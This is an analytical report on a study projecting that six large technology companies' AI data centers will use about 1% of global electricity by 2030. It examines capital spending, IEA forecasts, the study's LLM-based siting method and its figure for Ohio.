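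If electricity use doubles along with capacity, Amazon and Microsoft would together use about 254 TWh by around 2028, more than the study's conservative total for all six companies in 2030. That figure depends heavily on the water-based estimate for Amazon. If that estimate is double the true value and Google and Meta stop growing, the four companies would still use about 224 TWh by around 2028, 15 TWh less than the conservative total for 2030.

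Capital spending, the money that goes into buildings and long-lasting equipment, points the same way:

- Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026, across the whole company, according to Observer's *Why Andy Jassy Is Building AWS Faster Than Its Sales Are Growing* (2026).
- Alphabet expects $195 to $205 billion, more than a quarter of which it spent from July to September, as IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss, Ad Slowdown* (2026) reports.
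- Microsoft plans about $170 billion and Meta at least $135 billion, according to Martin (2026), in *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*.

That is at least $720 billion for four companies, compared with a little over $400 billion for five large technology companies in 2025, according to an IEA figure in Capacity's *AI data centres could triple electricity consumption by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Alphabet's finance chief expects spending to increase significantly in 2027, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026), and so does Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to UA.News' *Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026, mainly on AWS* (2026).

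Amazon typically pays for land, buildings and chips 6 to 24 months before it starts billing customers for them, so much of its 2026 spending will start earning money, and using electricity, in 2027 and 2028. Amazon has customer commitments for a substantial portion of that spending.

Construction sites are a more direct sign of growth than budgets. The United States had 1,163 data centers in operation in 2025 and 578 more under construction, according to the market tracker Clearview, cited in Connecticut Public's *Data center climate emissions are worse than previously thought, Harvard study finds* (2026). These data centers belong to many kinds of operators and vary in size, so the counts can't be converted into terawatt-hours. Microsoft alone added 24 data centers from July to September 2026 and 31 in the previous quarter, Martin reports.

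Spending is a poor measure of electricity, however. Amazon raised its 2026 plan from $200 billion to $220 billion because memory chips had become more expensive, according to Fortune (2026), so the extra 10% buys no more capacity. Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast from $190 billion to $175 billion after changing how it accounts for long leases, but its actual plans stayed the same, as CNA's *Microsoft says cash will keep flowing from AI, shares rise* explains. The gigawatt figures therefore deserve more weight than the dollar figures.

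### The case for slower growth

Money may be the most immediate limit. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, was negative $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September, according to Amazon (2026). Alphabet and Meta have also started spending more cash than they bring in. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle borrowed $218 billion through highly rated bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). It also cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest operators could spend $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations would bring in.

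That works only while lenders and shareholders accept it. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 10% after its October results. An analyst quoted in NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns* said data center companies have indicated that they may slow spending if necessary. Customer commitments also offer less protection than they seem to, because some of the largest come from AI developers that themselves depend on investors. OpenAI agreed in February to buy another $100 billion of computing from AWS over eight years.

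For now, though, demand exceeds supply. AWS sales grew 39% in the third quarter of 2026, and Jassy expects growth above 40% in both 2027 and 2028. He also expects AWS to be short of capacity through 2027, Fortune reports. Prices or product mix could explain part of the sales growth, so electricity use may not be rising as fast. But AWS has little reason to leave new servers switched off while it is short of capacity.

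Power shortages could limit growth even if there is enough demand. The research firm Gartner warns that grid supply will be insufficient by 2030, according to New Kerala's *Data Center Electricity Demand to Surge 26% Globally by 2026* (2026). Microsoft has already had delays, and its planned spending for 2026 partly reflects capacity that arrived late, according to ETV Bharat's *Microsoft Revenue Rises 19% To USD 92.3 Bn* (2026).

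Companies can bypass the grid by generating power on site, at about $160 to $170 per megawatt-hour. S&P Global says this is at least twice the typical price for large customers, and expects on-site generation to meet about a quarter of new data center demand by 2030. The electricity still costs little compared with the computers. If all 3.9 GW that AWS added in 2025 ran at full power on such electricity, the yearly bill would be about $5.6 billion, or less than 3% of Amazon's capital spending for 2026. The supply of turbines and the time it takes to install them probably limit on-site generation more than its cost does.

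Efficiency is the most common argument for slower growth, but also the weakest in the short run. Columbia Business School estimates that better chips, cooling and AI models can cut energy use by a factor of 10 to 40, but considers this unlikely to offset growth in demand fully. Microsoft, for example, quadrupled the amount of work its systems can process for Copilot, its AI assistant, in about half a year while continuing to add capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that efficiency gains were helping the company serve more demand, ETV Bharat reports. While customers are waiting for capacity, more efficient chips do more work on the same electricity. They reduce electricity use only when demand for computing grows more slowly than efficiency improves.

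According to RCR Wireless' *Power demand by DCs to surge 165% by 2030* (2025), Goldman Sachs says demand could fall short of that forecast if AI earnings grow more slowly or there are breakthroughs in efficiency. It says demand could also exceed the forecast, for example if chips need even more power.

A more general reason for caution is that forecasts of this kind may tend to be too high. London Economics International argues this in *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), written for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group. The bias is worst in forecasts that add up developers' requests for grid connections, since a developer can apply in several places for one project. Chen and colleagues' totals don't depend on such requests, so this bias affects them less.

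A result above 295 TWh looks more likely than one below 239 TWh. The companies have already spent most of their money for 2026 and have ordered or started much of what will run in 2027. The years from 2028 to 2030 are much harder to predict, because a financing crisis or a large efficiency gain would have time to take effect.

### What the published range leaves out

Chen and colleagues write that their scenarios vary the efficiency of all operating sites and the pace of new construction. In *Six companies’ AI data centers could use 1% of global electricity*, Turner also lists equipment efficiency among the things the researchers projected. But the equations for the totals have no efficiency term.

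The 10% may already allow for efficiency gains. If it doesn't, applying the 1% to 3% annual gains from the authors' site-level model would reduce the 2030 load at existing sites from 209 TWh to between 174 and 197 TWh.

The AI shares don't vary between scenarios either. The split between AI and other work is the same whether AI grows 35% a year or 15%. This is hard to believe, and it widens the range. A higher AI share in the optimistic scenario would lower the top of the range, and a lower share in the conservative scenario would raise the bottom.

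The range is also based on the assumption that the companies will grow at sites they control. Alphabet expects lower profit margins in the near term because it is using other companies' cloud capacity, CNA reports. The study's total probably excludes the electricity for that capacity, unless another of the six companies provides the capacity. Microsoft has signed $329.1 billion of data center leases that haven't started yet. Those buildings could add a lot to the six companies' electricity use if the study counts them as under Microsoft's control.

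## What "1% of global electricity" means

The 1% is the six companies' data centers' share of all the electricity the world will use in 2030. Chen and colleagues project that these data centers will use 239 to 295 TWh that year. Their preprint doesn't give the world total, but they write that the IEA's 945 TWh for all data centers in 2030 is approximately 3% of global power consumption. Dividing 945 by 0.03 gives a world total of about 31,500 TWh, which puts the six companies' share at 0.76% to 0.94%.

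One percent of global electricity would be 315 TWh, more than the total in even the optimistic scenario. "About 1%" is correct to the nearest whole percent, but it rounds up the result of every scenario, by almost a third in the conservative one.

### Choosing the world total

The 31,500 TWh figure is a rough estimate because any share from 2.5% to 3.5% rounds to 3%, so the world total could be anywhere from 27,000 to 37,800 TWh. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* gives a direct figure, projecting that world use will rise from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030.

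The agency's mid-2026 update has slightly higher numbers. According to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, the world used 28,600 TWh in 2025 and will use 30,700 TWh in 2027. The forecast ends there, but three more years of growth at 3.6% would bring the total to about 34,100 TWh by 2030.

| Source of the 2030 world total | World use (TWh) | Six companies' share |
|---|---|---|
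| 945 TWh as 3% of the total | 31,500 | 0.76–0.94% |
| IEA five-year forecast | 33,600 | 0.71–0.88% |
| IEA mid-year update, extended to 2030 | 34,100 | 0.70–0.87% |

The two IEA figures for 2025 differ by 400 TWh, which is more than the six companies would use in 2030 in any of the study's scenarios. The world total is so uncertain that the claim can't be much more precise than "a bit under 1%".

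The share would be smaller still if it were measured against electricity generation, because power plants produce more electricity than customers receive. The World Economic Forum cites an estimate by the International Data Center Authority, an industry body, that data centers draw 67.7 GW worldwide, or 1.9% of global generation. That is 593 TWh a year, which implies global generation of about 31,200 TWh, roughly a tenth more than consumption. The six companies' share of generation in 2030 would be about 0.64% to 0.79%.

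However, the study's figure for the companies' electricity use is probably too low. If the six companies used 150 TWh in 2024, as their disclosures suggest, the study's growth assumptions give 296 to 352 TWh in 2030. That is 0.88% to 1.05% of a global total of 33,600 TWh, so the popular 1% figure may be more accurate than the range it came from.

### Share of use and share of growth

The six companies used about 0.43% of the world's electricity in 2024, so their share is projected to roughly double by 2030. The IEA's five-year forecast is that world use will rise by about 6,200 TWh between 2024 and 2030, while the six companies' use is projected to rise by 121 to 177 TWh. They would therefore account for 1.9% to 2.8% of the growth, about three times their share of total use in 2030.

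The gap exists because the companies' electricity use grows 13% to 17% a year in the study, while the world's grows 3.6%. The share of growth is more useful for deciding how many new power plants to build, since existing plants already serve most current demand. The share of use is better for comparing the companies' total emissions with those of another industry.

According to the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025), all data centers together will use about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030 but account for around a tenth of the growth in electricity use up to then. Industrial motors, air conditioning and electric vehicles will each contribute more to that growth. Data centers' share of the growth is about 5% in emerging and developing economies, more than 20% in advanced economies and nearly half in the United States, where electricity use had barely grown for years.

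Chen and colleagues seem to have confused growth with total use when they describe the companies' increase as comparable to the yearly use of about 27 million US households. By ConsumerAffairs' figures, 82 TWh supplies 7.8 million average American homes, so 27 million homes would use 284 TWh, which is close to the companies' total use in the optimistic scenario. The increase alone would supply 12 to 17 million homes.

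Even the total is modest on a world scale. The IEA expects global electricity demand to grow by about 1,100 TWh a year through 2030. The 295 TWh in the optimistic scenario equals a little over three months of that growth.

### The study's cross-check

Chen and colleagues checked their range against the IEA's projection of 945 TWh. They took 70% of that for hyperscale data centers, and 40% of the result for the six companies, which gives 265 TWh, close to the middle of their range. They say this also "supports the credibility of the upper-bound scenario," but the optimistic total is 11% above 265 TWh and the conservative total is 10% below it, so the check supports both about equally.

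Multiplying 70% by 40% gives 28%, which is also the six companies' share of data center electricity in 2024 (118 of 415 TWh). The check is therefore equivalent to assuming that their share stays the same. The IEA projects that data centers' electricity use will grow to 2.28 times its 2024 level. Multiplying 118 TWh by 2.28 gives 269 TWh, almost the same answer, without using either percentage.

So the check shows that the companies' projected growth is similar to the IEA's projected growth for the whole industry. It does much less to confirm the level, because the two percentages would have to be reliable for that. The authors attribute the 70% to Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, and give no source for the 40%. The preprint's note on market shares, which also cites Synergy, nearly reverses the two, with 41% for hyperscale operators and 70% to 75% for the six companies.

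The table below applies each combination to the IEA's totals for 2030 and 2024.

| Hyperscale share of all data centers | Six companies' share of hyperscale | Six companies in 2030 (TWh) | Six companies in 2024 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 265 | 116 |
| 41% | 70–75% | 271–291 | 119–128 |
| 70% | 70–75% | 463–496 | 203–218 |
| 41% | 40% | 155 | 68 |

The bottom row's 2024 figure is too low, because Google, Microsoft and Meta alone used about 83 TWh that year. The third row's 2024 figure looks too high, since the companies' disclosures suggest a total of about 150 TWh. The remaining two rows, the published check and the version with the note's percentages, differ by only 6 to 26 TWh in 2030.

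The percentages in the note are probably the right way around, based on a rough test with US data. The 403 hyperscale sites in the Harvard-led team's count used 82 TWh in the year to April 2025, and Columbia Business School puts all US data centers at 180 TWh in 2024. On these figures, hyperscale sites used about 46% of the total, or 55% at the top of the team's range. The count is incomplete, so the real share is probably higher, but 46% is much closer to the note's 41% than to the 70% in the check.

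The assumption of a constant share matters more than the order of the percentages. Electricity use at all data centers grew by 17% in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, but it grew by 38% at Google's data centers and by 24% at Microsoft as a whole in its fiscal year. Unless electricity use at the other four grew much more slowly, the six companies gained share that year. Specialist AI clouds, xAI and Chinese operators could still take some of that share back by 2030. The study's range implies that the six companies will use 25% to 31% of the 945 TWh, so their share would fall in the conservative scenario, reversing the apparent gain in 2025.

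The check also can't reveal a mistake in the starting figure. If the 2024 figure were 150 TWh, the companies' share would be 36%, and the same method would give about 340 TWh in 2030, well above the published range.

### Projections for all data centers

The IEA has published three projections of data centers' electricity use in 2030 in less than two years. The first, from April 2025, was the 945 TWh that Chen and colleagues use. An update in 2026 estimated that data centers used 485 TWh in 2025 and projected 950 TWh for 2030. The agency then raised its projection to 1,000 TWh in the World Energy Outlook 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). This figure comes from a scenario based on governments' stated policies.

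| Projection | Starting point | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, April 2025 | 415 TWh in 2024 | 945 TWh |
| IEA, 2026 update | 485 TWh in 2025 | 950 TWh |
| IEA, World Energy Outlook 2026 | 17% growth in 2025 | 1,000 TWh |
| United Nations University | 448 TWh in 2025 | 935 TWh |

The four totals for 2030 are within 7% of one another, which makes them look more certain than they are. The IEA's April 2025 report also includes cases with faster or slower growth in AI use, more or fewer energy bottlenecks, and more efficient equipment. Across these cases, projected data center electricity use in 2035 ranges from 700 to 1,700 TWh, with 1,200 TWh in the central case. More efficient equipment alone would lower the central figure by 20%.

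Researchers disagree about how much electricity data centers use now. The Associated Press reports the United Nations University's estimate of 448 TWh for 2025, the IEA estimates 485 TWh, and the International Data Center Authority's figure of 67.7 GW comes to 593 TWh. The 145 TWh gap between the highest and lowest estimates is larger than the study's baseline for the six companies. Some of the gap may come from different definitions of a data center, such as whether a company's own server room counts.

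AI-focused data centers account for about 75% of the projected growth in electricity use by all data centers in the World Energy Outlook 2026. Their electricity use rose by 50% in 2025, and the IEA projects in its 2026 update that it will triple between 2025 and 2030. That is growth of about 25% a year, the same as the study's middle growth rate for AI at new sites.

As part of its evidence, the IEA tracks purpose-built AI data centers. By September 2026 it was tracking 93, with an inferred capacity of 17 GW, ten times as much as two years earlier. The same sites should reach about 50 GW when complete. They would then use 438 TWh a year at full power, or about 250 TWh at 57% of full power, the average that the Harvard-led estimate implies for Oregon's large sites. The outlook adds roughly 390 TWh at AI facilities between 2025 and 2030, so these sites could account for a large part of the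 projected growth, although some may not be finished by 2030 and some were already running in 2025.

### Projections for the United States

Estimates for the United States vary more than those for the world. EPRI estimates that data centers will use 9% to 17% of US generation in 2030. The Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) puts the share at 9% by 2030, up from roughly 4% in 2023, when data centers used 176 TWh. The International Data Center Authority expects the share to rise from 6% in 2025 to 12% by 2030 if nobody builds new grid capacity.

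The IEA's numbers are more consistent with the low end. The agency expects US electricity use to grow by a little over 420 TWh between 2025 and 2030, with data centers accounting for about half of that. If US data centers' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, as it did in the rest of the world, they used about 210 TWh that year and would use about 420 TWh in 2030, or roughly 9% of a US total of about 4,800 TWh.

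EPRI's high scenario doesn't fit any of the world projections above. At 17% of 4,800 TWh, American data centers alone would use about 800 TWh. The IEA's world total of 1,000 TWh would then leave 200 TWh for every other country, less than the roughly 235 TWh that data centers outside the United States already used in 2024. Either the high scenario won't happen, or the world projections are much too low.

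### Do such forecasts run high or low?

The argument that forecasts of data centers' electricity use are too high starts with developers' requests for grid connections, which can count the same project several times. London Economics International made this argument for an environmental group. ITIF, a think tank, makes a similar one in defense of data centers in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026). It rejects the charge that they are "hogging" the grid, partly because widely cited figures rely on speculative and duplicate requests. The two groups have such different aims that they have little reason to share a bias here.

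The IEA partly agrees. Planned data center capacity in Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas far exceeds the peak demand the local grids can support, and the agency expects developers won't build all of it. Even for data centers that open, developers often request a larger grid connection than is needed at first, and filling the buildings with servers takes time.

At least one past estimate was far too high. Brookings, a Washington think tank, cites a figure of 1,050 TWh for data centers worldwide by 2026. The IEA puts their use at 485 TWh in 2025. If that grows by 17% again in 2026, it will reach about 570 TWh, little more than half the figure Brookings cites. A wider definition could explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

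Rising efficiency is another reason to expect lower electricity use. The energy needed per AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten a year, according to the IEA. Replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would now use less than 4 TWh a year. But users are also moving to more demanding tasks. Generating a video or running an AI agent on a long job can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

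People who think the forecasts are too low note that forecasters have often had to raise them. EPRI's latest estimates of data center load are 60% higher than those it published in 2024. Data on the industry also go out of date quickly. The Harvard-led count stops in April 2025, which its lead author, Gianluca Guidi, described as basically "ancient history" in "AI time." Guidi told CBS News that more than twice as many large facilities are now running in the United States, with another 2,000 planned or under development.

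Spending has surged too. The IEA's 2026 update expected the largest technology companies' capital spending to rise by another 75% in 2026.

But a revision shows only that forecasters changed their minds. EPRI's old estimate for 2030 may have been too low, or the new one may be too high. Actual results are better evidence, but there are few of them. The IEA reports that the 17% growth in 2025 was in line with its projections, though that covers only one year.

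Both sides can be right because they are often talking about different forecasts. A utility that adds up connection requests in its own area can easily overestimate demand. A world total like the IEA's depends more on how many chips, transformers and turbines manufacturers can supply. The agency expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last through at least the end of 2027, so it has lowered the odds of very fast near-term growth. It sees more potential for demand to exceed its forecast after 2030.

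Recent evidence slightly favors data centers worldwide using more than 950 TWh in 2030. The IEA has raised its figure, and the six companies' plans for 2026 and 2027 imply faster growth than the study projects. Use seems unlikely to reach double the IEA's figure, because the manufacturers that would have to supply the equipment are already behind on orders.

### What a planner can do with a world share

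A share of global electricity is useful for answering global questions. Greenhouse gases have the same effect wherever a power plant releases them, so a climate researcher can use such shares to compare data centers with aluminum smelters or electric cars. In its April 2025 report, the IEA projected that data centers' emissions would stay below 1.5% of the energy sector's total through 2035, even with rapid growth in AI.

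Makers of power equipment also sell worldwide. Gas turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, and the IEA found that turbine makers' share prices have become more closely linked to AI. But the agency concluded that AI demand is too small to raise company valuations across the energy sector.

The 1% figure is much less useful to a grid planner, because there is no world grid to carry spare power from China to a server in Ohio. Data centers used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, but just over 4% in the United States, about 2% in Europe and 1.1% in China, according to Columbia Business School.

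The same adjustment changes the study's headline number. The United States accounted for 45% of the world's data center electricity use in 2024. If it accounts for 45% of the six companies' use in 2030, they will use 108 to 133 TWh there, or 2.2% to 2.8% of the country's electricity. Their US share is probably higher than 45%, because all six are American and the 45% average includes Chinese and European operators.

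National shares also hide regional concentration. Nearly half of US data center capacity is in five regional clusters. Fan (2026) identifies two main concerns about data centers' energy needs: extreme geographic concentration and a mismatch between the construction times of data centers and energy infrastructure. The changes in demand look small globally and even in some countries, but they are far more geographically concentrated than the demand from electric vehicles.

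Grid infrastructure takes years longer to build than data centers. A new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies, and waiting times for transformers and cables doubled in the three years before the IEA's April 2025 report. The agency estimated that about 20% of planned data center projects could face delays unless grids improve.

A yearly percentage also leaves out how demand changes from moment to moment. The power drawn by an AI data center's servers can repeatedly swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second, so operators are adding batteries. Two sites that each use 1 TWh a year count the same toward the 1%, even if one draws steady power and the other needs a much larger connection for its peaks.

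## How the study assigns electricity to places, and its figure for Ohio

Chen and colleagues divide each company's electricity among states and countries using two rules. They assign AI load at new sites to the places where a language model predicts the company will build, and all other load to the places where the company already had campuses at the end of 2024. These rules come from the preprint. The later article may use somewhat different ones, since its five largest hubs include Ohio instead of Texas.

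### From company documents to a map

The researchers collected texts from 2015 to 2025 about each company, including press releases, annual reports, government policy papers and news stories. A small open model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turned each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts on similar subjects. A search tool then found the texts closest to a query, such as a company's name followed by "2025-2030 data center investment or construction plans."

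GPT-4o-mini uses the retrieved texts to predict which regions the company is most likely to expand into. It also assesses their tone. Upbeat language about investment raises a region's predicted odds, while mentions of cost control, divestment or uncertain policy lower them.

For each site that is confirmed or has a high probability, GPT-4o-mini then estimates the number of chips and the other inputs to the site's AI load. The study splits the company's new AI load among places in proportion to the resulting estimates. If the estimated loads total 2 TWh in Ohio and 8 TWh elsewhere, Ohio gets 20%. The preprint doesn't say how probable a site must be to be included.

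The study also describes two ways of producing the probabilities. In one passage GPT-4o-mini produces them directly from the texts, and in another a formula calculates them. It is unclear how the two methods relate.

### A worked example with three regions

The formula multiplies a region's sentiment score by its relevance score, then divides by the sum of those products over all regions:

P(region) = (sentiment × relevance) ÷ (sum of sentiment × relevance over all regions)

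Sentiment runs from −1 to +1. Relevance measures how close a text's subject is to the query. The scores below are invented.

| Region | Sentiment | Relevance | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 56% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 30% |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 14% |

This works as long as every sentiment score is positive. If bad news lowers region C's sentiment to −0.4, its product becomes −0.28 and the sum falls to 0.58. Region A then has a "probability" of 97%, region B 52% and region C −48%. These still add to about 100%, but a negative probability has no meaning, and A and B can't both be that likely if the three regions are competing for one site.

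The problem is worse when all the news is bad. If the sentiment scores are −0.8, −0.5 and −0.2, the minus signs cancel and the formula again gives 56%, 30% and 14%, so the region with the worst news is ranked as the most likely place to build.

The authors may have fixed this in their code, though no fix appears in the preprint. The obvious fixes give different results. Setting negative scores to zero would give A 65%, B 35% and C 0%, while rescaling sentiment to run from 0 to 1 would give them 49%, 35% and 16%. Rescaling would also change the original example, doubling region C's probability from 14% to 28%.

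Another problem is that nothing in the formula reflects the size of a project. A text about a 50-megawatt building can be as relevant to the query as one about a 1-gigawatt campus. The authors write that regions that companies mention often get higher probabilities, but the formula has no term for the number of mentions either.

### Most of the load follows the 2024 campuses

The language model assigns a small share of the electricity to places, although the preprint describes it at length. Existing sites use 209 TWh in 2030 in every scenario, and the authors divide that load among places according to how many campuses each company had in each. They do the same with the non-AI part of the new load. If AI makes up 60% of the new load, the language model places about 18 of the 239 TWh in the conservative scenario (8%) and 52 of the 295 TWh in the optimistic one (17%).

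This probably explains why the places with the most electricity use in the preprint include Oregon, Iowa and Ireland. None of the three is listed among its North American clusters (Virginia, Texas, Ohio and North Carolina) or at the center of its European hub (the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Italy). They presumably rank high because the companies already had many campuses there.

Counting campuses ignores their size. If a company uses 20 TWh at ten campuses, three of them in Ohio, the rule assigns Ohio 6 TWh. But if the Ohio campuses have 200 megawatts of capacity each and the other seven have 50 each, Ohio has 63% of the capacity and should be assigned about 12.6 TWh.

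The rule also favors places that already had a lot of data center activity in 2024. If a company had no campus in a state by then, the state gets none of that company's existing load, which is reasonable, but it also gets none of the company's new non-AI load.

### Does upbeat language predict construction?

Chen and colleagues call the tone of corporate documents "an important predictor" of where companies will soon expand, but they cite no evidence for this and report no test of it.

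The idea has some merit, since a company that tells investors it has set aside $2 billion for a region will probably build there. But the useful information in that case is the $2 billion. A cheerful tone adds little, because companies describe most of their projects cheerfully.

News coverage could be misleading, because complaints about data centers tend to come from places that are getting a lot of them. WYSU's *AEP expects to double total power needed by 2030* (2026) reports that data centers and rising utility bills have set off a grassroots backlash in Ohio. Stories like that could lower Ohio's sentiment score while companies are building there quickly.

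A model could plausibly use the physical features of a place instead of tone. *Urban infrastructure and fossil fuel industrial legacy drive US data center siting* (Nature Cities, 2026) links the locations of American data centers to the two factors in its title. Such a model would be easier to check because it wouldn't depend on how a company's press office writes.

The authors could have tested their siting model against past openings, because they have a commercial database of the companies' sites with opening years. They write that the database supports validation of the siting probabilities, but the preprint gives no results from such a test. Its section on cross-validation only compares the worldwide total with the IEA's projection.

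A good test would use documents from before 2020 to predict where the companies built from 2020 to 2024. It would compare those predictions with a simple rule, such as assuming that each company expands where it already has campuses, to see whether the language model adds anything. The test would have to account for GPT-4o-mini's training data, which probably describes many of those sites because the model came out in 2024.

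### Do announced projects get built?

The evidence on this is unusually good in Ohio. AEP Ohio, a utility serving much of central and southern Ohio, had more than 30 GW of initial interest from data center developers before it introduced a tariff requiring financial commitments from them. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* reports how much of that interest remained at each stage.

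| Stage | Capacity (MW) | Share of initial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Initial interest | more than 30,000 | 100% |
| Formal request for a load study | 13,023 | at most 43% |
| Signed contract, by February 2026 | 5,642 | at most 19% |

More than four-fifths of the capacity dropped out before anyone had to build anything. At full power all year, 30 GW would use 263 TWh, roughly what the study projects for all six companies worldwide in 2030. A model that treats every expression of interest as a future data center would therefore greatly overestimate electricity use.

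The six companies' own announcements are probably more reliable than this, because the companies have more money than most developers and less reason to request connections for sites they may never use. The bigger problem with the announcements is timing. Amazon plans a large data center in the territory of AES Ohio, another utility. According to AES Ohio's *Load Growth* (2024), the site was due to start at 65 megawatts in September 2026 and rise to 480 megawatts by the end of its first phase. A siting model that places a data center correctly can therefore still be wrong about its load in a given year by a factor of seven.

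### What "a tenth of Ohio's electricity" compares

Turner's "one-tenth" is the ratio of the study's figure for 2030, more than 15 TWh, to Ohio's retail electricity sales in 2024, as reported by the US Energy Information Administration. One-tenth implies sales of about 150 TWh, or 143 to 158 TWh allowing for rounding.

If Ohio's sales grow in the meantime, the same 15 TWh will be a smaller share.

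| Yearly growth in Ohio's sales | Sales in 2030 (TWh) | Share for 15 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 10.0% |
| 1% | 159 | 9.4% |
| 2.4% | 173 | 8.7% |
| 4% | 190 | 7.9% |

The 2.4% is Chen and colleagues' growth rate for national demand. Growth in Ohio could be slower outside the areas with data centers. Koomey (2026), in *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association*, compared four major utility areas in the state from 2019 to 2026 and found significant growth in recent years only at AEP Ohio. Koomey, who has studied the electricity use of computers for decades, argues that explosive growth in demand is local.

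The 150 TWh includes electricity that large data centers in Ohio already used in 2024, so the 10% is not all new demand. Planners need to know how much of the 15 TWh Ohio doesn't already supply, which depends on how much the existing sites use.

### The Harvard-led count of Ohio's data centers

The best public estimate comes from the Harvard-led team's *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026). The team started with 675 large sites listed by Baxtel, a company that tracks data centers. They matched the addresses to building outlines, checked them against satellite and aerial images, and kept the 403 sites whose floor area they could determine.

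Baxtel had data on the power capacity of 397 of these sites. The researchers estimated the capacity of the other six with a statistical model based on floor area, climate and grid region. They then multiplied each site's capacity by the hours in a year and by a load factor, the average draw as a share of capacity. Their central load factor was 58%, and they also tried 48%, 66.3% and 70%.

The team found 38 sites in Ohio, behind only Virginia with 142 and Oregon with 56. The Ohio sites used 8.8 TWh of electricity in the year to April 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 terawatts of electricity*. That is about 5.9% of Ohio's 2024 retail electricity sales. The figure would be 7.3 TWh with the lowest load factor and 10.6 TWh with the highest.

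So Ohio's large data centers were already more than halfway to 15 TWh in early 2025. If the six companies used all of the 8.8 TWh, only about 6 TWh of the study's figure would be new, equal to 4% of the state's 2024 electricity sales.

Some of this electricity probably belongs to others, because the count includes landlords that serve big technology companies, and some of their buildings may not meet the study's test of company control. But the researchers also had to leave out 272 of the sites they identified. They estimate that their sample covers 56% to 82% of the electricity used by large American data centers. If coverage in Ohio matches the central national estimate of 68%, the state's large data centers used about 13 TWh.

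In Virginia, the Harvard-led estimate is about 15% of the state's electricity sales. Dominion Energy, the state's largest electricity seller, estimates that data centers bought 28% of what its Virginia subsidiary sold last year, Grist reports. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable because they cover different territories and types of data center, but the difference suggests that the sample misses a lot of data centers' electricity use.

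Guidi and colleagues warn against treating their totals as a minimum, because the load factor could be too high. Outsiders can't check the list of Ohio sites, since an agreement with the data provider keeps it private.

### How well counting sites works

The Harvard-led figures can also test the study's rule for existing load. If each site counted equally, a state's share of the electricity would match its share of the sites.

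| State | Share of the 403 sites | Share of their electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 35% | 26% |
| Oregon | 14% | 14% |
| Ohio | 9% | 11% |
| Iowa | 6% | 9% |
| Texas | 5% | 6% |
| Nebraska | 2% | 4% |

The rule works well for Oregon and Texas, but it assigns too much electricity to Virginia and less than half of what it should to Nebraska. It would assign Ohio about an eighth too little. This test is only rough because Chen and colleagues count whole campuses for six companies, while the Harvard-led team counts facilities, several of which can share a campus.

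The same data support the decision to replace Texas with Ohio. The four states with the highest electricity use in the Harvard-led estimate are Virginia, Oregon, Ohio and Iowa, the same four American hubs that The Times Leader quotes from the published article. Texas is a distant fifth at 4.6 TWh. The two teams used different commercial databases, so their agreement is some evidence that the list is right.

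However, this evidence shows where data centers were in 2024, and Texas may catch up. In May 2026, American Electric Power (AEP), the parent company of AEP Ohio, attributed 53 of the 63 GW it expected by 2030 to Texas and Ohio, according to WYSU.

### What Ohio's utilities expect

Utilities' forecasts for Ohio are much higher than the study's figure, but they cover all customers and have changed a lot. Each year utilities report large new loads to PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states, including Ohio. AEP's *2024 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2024) puts the total load added at AEP Ohio at 4,443 megawatts by 2029 and 11,421 megawatts by 2030.

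Most of the jump comes from the way AEP counted customers who hadn't signed contracts, not from an expected construction boom in that one year. AEP started with 35 GW of requests, kept the 11.2 GW whose developers controlled the land, and took 60% of that, based on the minimum in its tariff rules. The result was 6.7 GW.

AEP told PJM that these customers couldn't sign because there wasn't enough transmission capacity, so AEP had assigned all of their load to 2030. PJM's staff asked AEP to spread the load over three years instead.

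AEP later tightened the rules for including new loads in the forecast. According to its September 2025 presentation to PJM (AEP, 2025), it included a new load only if there was a signed agreement, and it took the pace of growth from the schedules in customers' contracts.

Customers have signed contracts for 5,642 megawatts under AEP Ohio's data center tariff, including 4,842 megawatts in central Ohio, and all of it should be in service by 2030. AEP Ohio had already signed contracts for 12,219 megawatts before the tariff, according to The Highland County Press' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff working*. The utility expects the combined total of almost 18,000 megawatts to come online by 2035.

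WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court* gives a peak demand of 8 to 10.5 GW for "all Ohio customers." This must mean AEP Ohio's customers, because the state's 150 TWh a year averages 17 GW. The new contracts alone would therefore add demand equal to more than half of AEP Ohio's current peak.

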